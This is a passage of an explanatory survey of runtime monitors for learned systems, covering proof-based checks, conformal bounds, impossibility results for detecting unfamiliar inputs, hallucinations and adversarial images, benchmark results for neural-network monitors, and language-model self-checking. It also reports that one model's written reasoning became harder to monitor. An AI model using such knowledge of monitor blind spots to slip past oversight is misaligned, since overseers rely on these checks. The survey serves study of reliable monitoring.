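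Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, in two ways. In *transcript learning*, the network imitates recorded answers and proofs that the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the network generates its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method works only if the network already succeeds some of the time. The network found the right divisor almost every time, but after transcript learning it proved only about 60% of its answers. Verifier feedback raised this to about 78%, and transcripts that included intermediate steps of the calculation raised it to 96%.

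A system that used only the proved answers would have had a residual error of zero throughout, but at first it would have halted on about 40% of the inputs, nearly all of which the network had answered correctly. Unusual inputs might lower β and make the system halt more often, but the verifier would still reject every wrong divisor. This is a much stronger guarantee than a measured detection rate, which can fall when the inputs change.

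The guarantee comes from the verifier, which is hand-crafted and separate from the model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead trains the verifier as well as the model, which could extend the idea to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand. But the trained verifier's soundness then has to be tested, unless someone can prove it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers human verifiers, who can make mistakes. It therefore distinguishes a limit on false acceptance that holds for every prover strategy from a limit on the average error over a set of tasks.

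Interactive proofs exist for a very large class of mathematical problems, but a road sign's true meaning depends on more than the image. If mud makes a 30 look exactly like an 80, the same image can come from either sign. A verifier that sees only the image must treat the label "80" the same way in both cases, so it cannot be both complete and sound. Similarly, a monitor whose evidence all comes through the camera will flag the muddy signs exactly as often as it falsely flags the genuine 80s that look identical.

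Some proofs about learned components address claims other than whether a particular output is correct. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes how a client can check that an untrusted server ran the agreed model on a query. This check establishes that the output is f(x), but not that f(x) = Ω(x). *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) deals with statistical claims about a whole model, which are closer to what a manufacturer tells a regulator than to what a passenger wants to know about one sign.

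### Bounds on the error among answered cases

Without a verifier, engineers can still prove limits on how often a system will be wrong. In *selective prediction*, a component answers only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold, and engineers use labelled examples, called calibration data, to bound the error rate among the cases it answers.

Suppose a sign reader correctly answers all 300 calibration signs that score above a threshold fixed in advance. If its true error rate on such signs were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If they tried ten thresholds on the same signs and kept the most convenient, that threshold might have done well by luck. They can allow for this by dividing the 5% risk among the ten thresholds, which raises the requirement to about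 530 answers without an error.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv gave a general procedure that searches for a threshold and corrects for the search. On a large collection of photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the network's five best guesses would include the right label at least 98% of the time, if the network answered for only about 60% of the images.

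*Conformal prediction* produces a set of labels instead of a single one. With 99 calibration signs and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration sign, compute a score that is high when the network gave the true label little support.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new sign, output every label whose score does not exceed the limit.

The proof needs no assumption about how the network works. If the new sign comes from the same source as the calibration signs, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is a 90% chance that it falls in the lowest 90, in which case the true label is in the set.

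A car could adopt a speed limit when the set contains one label and stop when it contains several. But the 90% is an average over all signs, so it may not hold for the signs on which the car acts. Out of 1,000 signs, about 100 sets will lack the true label. If only 500 sets contain a single label, all 100 misses could be among them, and the car would be wrong on 20% of the signs it acts on. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2023), Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès adapted the ranking argument to bound the expected share of errors among the selected cases, which is closer to what the car needs.

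Selective prediction and conformal methods both assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, as if someone had shuffled all the signs together and set some aside at random for calibration. Fog on the road breaks this assumption, so the proved bound no longer applies.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound holds only on average. If a tenth of the signs appear at night, a conformal method could include the true label 95% of the time by day and 45% of the time at night, and reach 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for night if they recognize the need and have enough labelled night-time signs.

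### Why no method detects every unfamiliar input

A monitor that detects when new inputs stop resembling the old ones could warn users that these bounds no longer apply. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigate when a system can learn to detect this change from familiar examples alone. The work extends their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*.

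In Fang and colleagues' model, a learning method receives n labelled examples from the familiar classes and produces a rule that gives each new input one of the familiar labels or the label "unfamiliar". The new inputs are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in an unknown proportion. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable for a set of situations if some method gets as close as desired to the best available rule in all of them, once n is large enough. The same n must be enough for every situation in the set.

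No method can reliably learn the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone if the two kinds of input can overlap. Suppose a certain type of blurred image makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and all other inputs are easy to tell apart. Passing the blurred images misses 40% of the unfamiliar inputs, while halting them rejects 20% of the familiar ones. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, passing them gives an error rate of 4% and halting them gives 18%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the error rates are 36% for passing and 2% for halting. The best rule therefore depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, which cannot be learned from any number of familiar examples. A method that approaches the best rule in one case must fall short in the other. Fang and colleagues conclude that no method works in all possible situations, unless the rules it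 can choose from are all effectively the same.

One might hope that the problem disappears if the two kinds of input never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that it remains under three conditions:

- for any input, some available rule labels it unfamiliar;
- the available rules can accept arbitrarily many inputs as familiar;
- the rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can divide into two groups in every possible way.

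The third condition, a finite VC dimension, normally holds for neural networks of a fixed size. In ordinary classification it usually means that a learner can generalise from limited data, but here it is an obstacle. Take m inputs that some rule accepts as familiar. Any non-empty selection of them could be the truly familiar ones, and a successful method must be able to accept that selection and reject each of the others, since any of those could be the unfamiliar input it meets. The rules must therefore be able to divide the m inputs in practically every way. Because m can be arbitrarily large, a successful method needs rules with an infinite VC dimension.

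A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so this theorem does not strictly apply to it. With finitely many images, detection can be learnable, but only with a very flexible family of rules. In the simplest case, with one familiar class, Fang and colleagues show that the family must contain every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything.

Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection is learnable. If engineers consider only a fixed, finite number of familiar data sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, one rule can be nearly the best both at classifying its inputs and at rejecting all the unfamiliar inputs that may occur with it. This condition is plausible when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. They therefore recommend different detectors for different settings and advise against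 expecting a universal one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these negative results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which the same number of examples must be enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, in which the number may depend on the problem. Several of the impossibility results become possibility results under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. Uniform learnability still matters for certifying a monitor, because it gives a sufficient number of examples before anyone knows which problem the monitor will face.

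Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the network's mistakes on familiar inputs, so none of these theorems is directly about detecting errors.

### Detecting false statements from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a result about detecting hallucinations, the false statements a language model produces. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. One of them is the real world, but the detector is not told which. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model can produce any particular statement. After each step, it guesses whether everything the model can produce is true. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

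A simple case shows how this can fail. Let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world all of them are true, and in each of the others only those from 1 to some n are. The language model can produce every number. An adversary first shows the detector only the number 1, again and again. If that went on forever, 1 would be the only true statement, so a working detector must at some point announce that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector announces this again, then adds 3, and so on. In the end every number appears, so every number is true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has announced endlessly often that it does. (Karbasi and colleagues' own illustration uses the multiples of an unknown number, but that case is solvable, because the smallest number shown eventually reveals which one it is.)

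Their general theorem is that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out which world is real from true statements alone. Once a learner has identified the world, it can go through all statements in order and look for one that the model can produce but that is false there. Conversely, if detection is possible, the learner can go through the possible worlds in order and discard any that conflict with a true statement it has seen. A wrong world survives this only if it contains all the true statements and some false ones. The learner then gives each surviving world to the detector as if it were a language model. The detector eventually flags the false statements, which rules out the wrong worlds, so the first world left is the real one.

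Identifying the world in this way is rarely possible. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that it fails even for the regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

Detection becomes possible for every countable list of possible worlds if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. Karbasi and colleagues assume that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. The detector guesses that the model does not hallucinate until it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. Such a statement will eventually appear if the model can produce any falsehood, and otherwise the guess is correct from the start.

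Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback. The support is rather indirect, because no team of experts labels every possible statement, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many labels a useful detector would need. The detector can also never confirm that the model is free of falsehoods.

The impossibility result concerns a model's entire range of outputs, whereas a runtime monitor judges one output at a time. In the same setting, a monitor can in principle judge a single statement even without labelled errors, by rejecting it until it appears among the examples of true statements and accepting it from then on. Its verdict will eventually be right, but this amounts to waiting for someone else to confirm the statement.

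### Detecting deliberate alterations

An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting such an image is nearly as hard as labelling it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag the image.

A road-sign reader might have a detector that copes with changes of up to 8 brightness levels in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. This means that the reader labels the original image correctly and that, for every altered version within that range, either the detector rejects the image or the reader labels it correctly. Tramèr uses such a reader to build a classifier that always gives a label and is correct for changes of up to 4 levels. If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier gives the reader's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier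 searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and gives the reader's label for that image.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within 4 levels of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within 4 levels of the altered one, so it is within 8 levels of the original, where the detector accepts only correct labels.

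The link also holds in the other direction. One can turn a classifier that is correct for changes of up to 4 levels into a detector for changes of up to 8. The detector accepts a label only if the classifier gives it to every image within 4 levels. If an image has been altered by up to 8 levels, the midpoint between it and the original is within 4 levels of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the image.

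For a deep network, the search through nearby images would take far too long to be practical, so a fast detector might exist where no fast classifier does. This limitation and the halved distance are why Tramèr's title includes the word "nearly". Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because growing evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by computing time, and his construction needs no extra data.

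He used it to test whether published claims were plausible. On a standard set of small photographs, a detector that was 90% reliable against changes of 8 levels would imply a classifier that was 90% reliable against changes of 4, but the best known classifier was only about 79% reliable. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Attacks published by Carlini and Wagner in 2017, and by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, had already completely defeated many of the published detectors.

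Tramèr's theorem assumes an attacker who can choose the worst possible change, so it doesn't limit how well a monitor can detect ordinary blur or dirt. It also assumes that the detector uses only the altered image. It doesn't cover a monitor that also checks a stored map of speed limits, because changing the pixels doesn't change the map.

### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list. This is not a general barrier to self-checking, because a runtime monitor's task is to catch wrong outputs at an acceptable rate, and it can do that without proving any theory consistent. Freivalds' test catches practically every wrong matrix product, and no muddy-sign monitor that sees only the image can catch practically every wrong output, but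 neither fact follows from Gödel's theorem.

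## Laboratory tests of monitors inside image-recognition networks

Engineers have to measure the detection rate of a monitor for a road-sign reader, because no theorem gives it. They run the network and its monitor on a test set of labelled images kept out of training, and count how many of the network's wrong labels and how many of its correct ones the monitor stops. Many of the monitors tested this way use the network's internal activity, which is available for every image.

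### Comparing neuron patterns with those seen in training

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, made use of a common type of artificial neuron that outputs either a positive number or zero. If each neuron counts as on or off, the activity of a layer of 40 neurons becomes a string of 40 ones and zeros. Their monitor works as follows:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again. For each image that the network labels correctly, record the pattern in a layer near the output, and keep a separate list of patterns for each label.
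2. Widen each list by adding every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ positions. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
3. In operation, look for the new image's pattern in the widened list for the label that the network gave, and raise an alarm if it isn't there.

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the training signs labelled 80 produced the patterns 11010 and 11000. With γ = 1, a new sign labelled 80 passes if its pattern is 11011, which differs from 11010 in one position. One with the pattern 00011 raises an alarm because it differs from the nearest recorded pattern in three positions.

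A larger γ makes the monitor more permissive. Cheng and colleagues tested three values of γ on a network that reads handwritten digits and mislabels 1.19% of them. The last column below can be calculated from that error rate and the other two columns.

| γ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that mark a real error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | about 37% |
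| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | about 16% |

At γ = 2, the monitor flags 0.6% of images. The network is wrong about nearly a third of those, but the monitor misses five out of six of the network's errors.

Cheng and colleagues also monitored the label "stop" in a network for German road signs. At γ = 3, the monitor raised an alarm on 4.58% of the images, and 54.54% of those alarms were on images the network had misclassified. These percentages match 11 alarms among 240 images, six of them on misclassified images, so a few different images could have changed the result considerably.

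Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor should be relatively easy to certify, because whenever it reports an unseen pattern, that pattern is absent from the list. The label may still be correct, however, as it was for about nine out of ten alarms on the handwritten digits at γ = 0.

Later designs recorded the range of each neuron's values instead of only whether it was on or off. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, recorded ranges for wrong labels as well as correct ones. Their monitor accepts a label if the neurons' values for a new input fall only within the ranges for correct labels, reports uncertainty if they fall within both kinds of range, and otherwise rejects the label. Frequent uncertainty may mean that the network's internal activity does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.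 But the ranges for wrong labels can describe only errors that someone has already collected.

### SelfChecker's vote among the layers

A network sometimes reaches the right answer in a middle layer and then changes it to a wrong one. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, built SelfChecker to exploit this. It works in five steps:

1. For each layer and each label, SelfChecker estimates how densely the training images fill the space of possible activity. It places a small bell-shaped curve on each training example and adds the curves together, so the density is high where many examples lie close to one another.
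2. For a new image, each layer names the label whose density is highest at that image's activity.
3. Only some layers vote. Before deployment, SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on a second set of labelled images. For each label the network can give, it keeps the combination that best predicts errors.
4. If most of the chosen layers name a different label from the network's, SelfChecker provisionally raises an alarm.
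5. A second, weighted vote produces an alternative label. If this matches the network's label, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. If the first vote raised no alarm but the alternative differs from the network's label, it raises one.

Xiao and colleagues describe a handwritten 6 that a network labelled 1. The predictions from its three layers were 1, 6 and 6, so most of them differed from the final answer. For a handwritten 3 that the network labelled correctly, the layer predictions were 3, 3 and 2. A monitor using only the last of these layers would have raised a false alarm, so the choice of layers matters.

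On one network that classifies pictures of clothing, taking a vote among the chosen layers instead of all the layers raised the share of errors caught from 33% to 51% and the false alarm rate from 2.5% to 3.5%. On another network for the same pictures, the same change reduced false alarms from 323 to 91, but also reduced correct alarms from 402 to 376.

### SelfChecker's results

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on handwritten digits, clothing, and two sets of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. They used three types of network, for a total of ten combinations of image set and network. On average, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong labels and 2.04% of correct ones. The earlier Bayes calculation used these averages, but the detection rate ranged from about 42% to 84% across the combinations. The table shows four of the ten, with the residual error calculated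 from the other columns.

| Images and network | Network's error rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvNet | 0.64% | 62.5% | 0.23% | 0.24% |
| Clothing, ConvNet | 7.87% | 41.6% | 0.51% | 4.8% |
| Photographs in 10 classes, ConvNet | 19.55% | 61.9% | 2.04% | 8.6% |
| Photographs in 100 classes, VGG-16 | 33.21% | 84.2% | 6.57% | 7.7% |

The network in the last row has the highest detection rate, but the labels its monitor passes are wrong more often than those passed for the clothing network, which has the lowest detection rate.

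Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other monitors. Dissector trains extra small classifiers on the network's internal layers and checks them against one another. It caught almost as many errors as SelfChecker, 60.13% on average, but its false alarm rate averaged about 7.7%. ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate the probability the first one gave to the true label. It caught 54.30% of the errors, with false alarms on about 4% of correct labels. SelfOracle, which measures how well another network can reconstruct the input, caught only 10.65%. Its designers built it for video, in which successive frames change little, so separate photographs were an unfavourable test.

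The driving tests were closer to the setting SelfOracle was designed for. Xiao and colleagues ran two networks that steer a car, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, on recorded images. They counted a predicted steering angle as wrong when its error exceeded a cut-off they had derived from other recordings. For DAVE-2, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 errors and SelfOracle caught 156, but SelfChecker's false alarm rate was higher, at 9.37% against 7.29%. For Chauffeur, SelfChecker caught 93% of the errors and SelfOracle 81%, with similar false alarm rates. Because errors were rare, SelfChecker raised roughly two false alarms for every correct one on DAVE-2 and about three on Chauffeur. Xiao and colleagues ran each driving experiment only once.

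SelfChecker is better at detecting errors than at correcting them. Replacing the network's label with SelfChecker's alternative after each alarm raised accuracy by an average of about 0.14 percentage points on the image sets with 10 classes, but lowered it by about 0.65 points on the set with 100 classes.

All these results depend on the training and validation images resembling those the network will process in operation, an assumption Xiao and colleagues state. SelfChecker uses those training and validation images both to estimate the densities and to choose the layers. If they include no muddy signs, nobody knows how the chosen layers will vote on one. In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues added slight random noise to the test images and found similar performance, but mud or thick fog changes an image much more. The researchers suggest that a separate monitor could first check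 whether an input is unfamiliar.

Their comparison also left out the simplest alternative, a monitor that halts whenever the network's confidence score, the highest probability it gives to any label, is too low. Xiao and colleagues considered confidence scores unreliable because 63% of one network's wrong labels had a score above 80%. But a monitor with a higher threshold, such as 99%, could still be useful if wrong labels tend to receive lower scores than correct ones. Later comparisons tested whether they do.

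### Whether a monitor improves the whole classifier

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 sets of images. One tried to reconstruct the input, another compared the network's internal activity with recorded ranges, and the third, called ODIN, used an adjusted confidence score. The test sets contained unknown classes, noise, bad weather, severe camera faults and deliberate attacks.

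Whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the system discarded the network's label. Ferreira and colleagues scored the network and monitor together, counting it as a mistake to discard a correct label or keep a wrong one. The score was 1 for a system that is always right and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

On familiar road signs, the network scored 0.96 without a monitor and between 0.50 and 0.64 with one. On familiar photographs, adding a monitor lowered the score from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The scores fell because the monitors discarded too many correct labels. In one test, the monitor ODIN flagged every unfamiliar road sign but also 99% of the familiar ones.

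Performance on unfamiliar images varied so widely that testing a monitor under only one condition could mislead. The monitor that reconstructs images scored 0.81 at detecting road signs covered by heavy simulated snow, but −0.28, worse than chance, at detecting them in heavy fog. On the photographs, it scored about zero for snow and 0.47 for fog.

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the three monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Most of their results support this, but the classifier was a small network of an old design, and they had to choose some of the alarm thresholds themselves because the monitors' inventors had not specified them. The benchmark is stronger evidence that a monitor can degrade a good classifier than that monitors in general do not work.

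### Why unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are different targets

Many monitors are built to detect unfamiliar inputs because their designers assume that the network's output on them is likely to be wrong. For example, *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues) describes the problem as detecting inputs that fall outside the training data and for which the network's predictions therefore cannot be trusted.

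An experiment by Guérin and colleagues shows how much detecting unfamiliar inputs can differ from detecting wrong outputs. Their network labelled 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and 80.4% when they doubled the brightness. A perfect detector of these brightened photographs would therefore discard about four correct labels for every wrong one, and it would miss the 6.3% of ordinary photographs that the network mislabels. At four times the original brightness, accuracy fell to 37.9%, so the same detector would discard more wrong labels than correct ones. Whether unfamiliarity is a good reason to halt depends on how well the network handles the specific change.

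Guérin and colleagues then measured how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated this detector using their knowledge of which images they had altered or taken from another collection. They tested it on two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, for a total of 54 cases. The detector did best on images of classes that the network had never learned, which the network always mislabels. Even there, it missed more than 7% of all errors in the typical case, because the network also mislabelled familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also discarded many correct labels.

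Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the test measures catching errors or catching unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on the same 54 cases. Outside-the-Box, which checks internal activity against recorded ranges, was clearly the best at catching errors, although it also raised many false alarms. It did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. A buyer who chose a monitor by its published scores for catching unfamiliar images could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

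They also found that a monitor can easily be improved by leaving out the training images that its network mislabels. One of their networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 will treat the activity behind those errors as normal. Leaving such images out raised the average detection rate of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. Cheng and colleagues' monitor already leaves these images out.

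Some more recent advice still treats the two targets as interchangeable. In 2025, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggested in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that engineers may be able to verify a monitor of correctness just by testing whether it flags artificially altered images. A monitor could pass this test perfectly on the photographs of doubled brightness even though four out of five of its alarms would be false.

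Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most of these monitors are not even suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other because the image shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. Confidence-based monitors detect when the network's output is split between known labels, and monitors based on internal activity detect when that activity is unusual, but an unfamiliar image may cause neither.

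Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs produced much the same internal activity as cats. A standard monitor, which measures the distance between new activity and the training activity, had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar images. The AUROC is the probability that the monitor measures a greater distance for a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than for a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

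To test whether a better monitor could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, researchers trained a simple classifier directly on the network's internal activity for both kinds, an advantage no real monitor has. On difficult image sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two. A more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better, but no monitor can detect a difference that is absent from the network's activity. Where a difference did exist, using only the most informative parts of the activity improved the standard monitor by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the parts that worked best for one type of unfamiliar image made the monitor worse at detecting others, so a designer would need to know in advance which types to expect.

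### Newer comparisons under changed conditions

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) introduced the first benchmark to compare leading monitors from several research fields on a wide range of changes to the images. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, cite it as evidence that no other score calculated from a network's final outputs consistently beats the plain confidence score.

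Shin and Kim tested 19 existing monitors, including the confidence score, and one of their own. They measured how well each monitor separated correct labels from wrong ones on five main networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, testing each network on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. The confidence score did better than every monitor that relied only on internal activity. On the ViT-B/16 network, its average AUROC was 0.854, which means that a correct label had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 85% of the time. The best monitor based on internal activity scored 0.826. A well-known distance monitor scored 0.423, which is worse than guessing, although it scored 0.807 on another network.

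Shin and Kim attribute this to training, which concentrates the information that separates the classes in the parts of the activity that the final layer uses. A distance monitor therefore mostly repeats what the confidence score already reflects. Their monitor, CANARY, removes those parts and compares what remains with the remainder from correctly labelled training images in the same class. It then combines the result with the confidence score.

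CANARY separated correct from wrong labels at least as well as confidence alone in 379 of 385 combinations of network and image set, and the six losses were tiny. Most of the gains were also small: the average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for the network with the weakest confidence score. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the image produces network activity entirely typical of the wrong class, as when mud makes a 30 speed-limit sign look exactly like an 80.

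The comparison is a limited guide to realistic conditions because 75 of its 77 image sets contain artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The two natural sets, of difficult photographs and artistic renditions, have little effect on the averages. CANARY's largest gains came on natural images, including another collection that Shin and Kim held back for a final test. They did not test SelfChecker or Cheng and colleagues' monitor, so their results do not show whether either would beat the confidence score.

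Other monitors judge a whole batch of images instead of a single output. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports tests of three types of network on aerial photographs. All three were accurate on new images from the collection that supplied their training data, but less accurate on two other collections. The monitors were better at detecting a change of collection when they examined more images at a time. They could warn an operator that conditions had changed and the old error rate might no longer apply, but they could not identify which labels were wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggested a similar use for their monitor, since engineers could treat a rise in unseen patterns as a sign that a network needs updating.

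### Errors that nobody collected

When a network is very accurate, a test on labelled images may include too few errors to measure a monitor's detection rate precisely. The digit network in SelfChecker's tests mislabelled only 64 of 10,000 images, and SelfChecker caught 40 of those errors. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate on such errors could plausibly be between about 50% and 74%. Engineers can narrow this range by testing on more labelled images of the same type.

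Adding more images of the same type to a test set does not show how well a monitor catches errors whose cause is missing from the set. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of the errors in a large test set, but a fifth of the errors on the road come from muddy signs, which the test set lacks. The monitor might catch all of the muddy-sign errors or none of them, so even if it catches 60% of the other errors, its detection rate on the road could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. If muddy signs caused half of the errors, the range would be 30% to 80%.

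Artificial mud, snow and fog can fill some of these gaps, but only for conditions someone has thought of. They may also affect the network differently from real ones. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend keeping records during operation so that engineers can study the failures a monitor missed. To find those failures, someone has to label a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm.

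## Experiments on language models that check their own answers

A language model generates text piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. It can also take one of its own answers as input and assess it. Engineers use these features for self-monitoring, either by prompting the model to judge its answer or by looking for signs of error in repeated answers and in the network's internal states. Papers often call the first method "self-verification", although a model's approval of its own answer does not show that the answer is correct.

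### Telling a useful check from a lucky retry

In the first studies, language models struggled to check their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and often made their answers worse by revising them. This is how Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), summarise *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) and 2024 work on reasoning and planning tasks by Kaya Stechly and colleagues. Samanta and colleagues also cite Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), on a "blind spot" in self-correction, for the view that apparent gains often come from simply trying again.

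A model can correct a wrong answer just by trying again, without recognising that the first answer was wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and it answers them all again from scratch. It will fix 60% of its wrong answers but also replace 40% of its right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy will stay at 60%. Revision improves accuracy only if something directs it towards the wrong answers.

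In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) directly measure how much checking improves accuracy. They use *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the terms used for other monitors, this is the component's error rate minus the residual error. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the check accepts 570 of the right answers and 300 of the wrong ones, then 570 of the 870 accepted answers are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65.5%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points.

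A check's accuracy can be misleading. A check that accepts every answer from a model that is 90% accurate is right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts real improvements by pairing 12 models in all 144 combinations. In each pair, one model kept answering until the other accepted an answer, up to ten attempts. The predicted gain matched the actual improvement more closely as the limit rose from three attempts to ten.

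### Why models accept their own mistakes

The full study covered 37 openly available models and nine sets of questions, which ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to social science. Lu and colleagues grouped the models into families, each a single generation of models in several sizes. They compared each model's judgments of its own answers, answers from its family and answers from other families.

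Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from models in other families. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own answers. These stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Extra training in reasoning widened the difference. It made the Qwen3 models much better at solving problems but reduced what they gained from checking their own answers.

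One explanation is that strong models already check their work while solving a problem, so few errors remain for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from checking their own answers, while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing.

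A phrase like "let me check" does not show that a check took place. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most such passages have little effect on the final answer. If so, they are unlikely to already provide the benefit of a separate check. Written reasoning may also be a poor basis for an external monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that such reasoning had become less dependable to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra.

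The other explanation is that a model tends to accept whatever resembles its own work. Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar they were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. For models from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose. A second similarity measure gave results in the same direction. This is a correlation, and similar wording may account for some of it, but it is what we would expect if models with similar reasoning share failures.

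Independence is a matter of degree here too. The study counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, although they are successive generations from the same developer.

Asking the same model to check an answer repeatedly helps little. In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, a single self-check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and left 66.9% of correct ones unflagged. A majority vote among nine self-checks raised these rates only to 70.2% and 69.9%. If the nine verdicts had been independent and equally accurate on every answer, the vote would have raised them to about 88% and 86%. The actual improvement was much smaller because the verdicts tended to be right or wrong together.

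### Tasks on which checking is easier than answering

Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, on a standard type of logic puzzle and on two sets of mathematics problems than on questions of fact. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, since anyone can look for repeated digits. To check an answer about who discovered an element, a model needs much the same knowledge as it needed to give the answer.

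Matrix multiplication was not among the tasks with large gains, and Lu and colleagues say that checking a product offers no shortcut. Freivalds' test checks a product faster than recomputing it, at least for large matrices, but a model that simply repeats the multiplication does not benefit from it. How easy a task is to check therefore depends on the checking method as well as the task.

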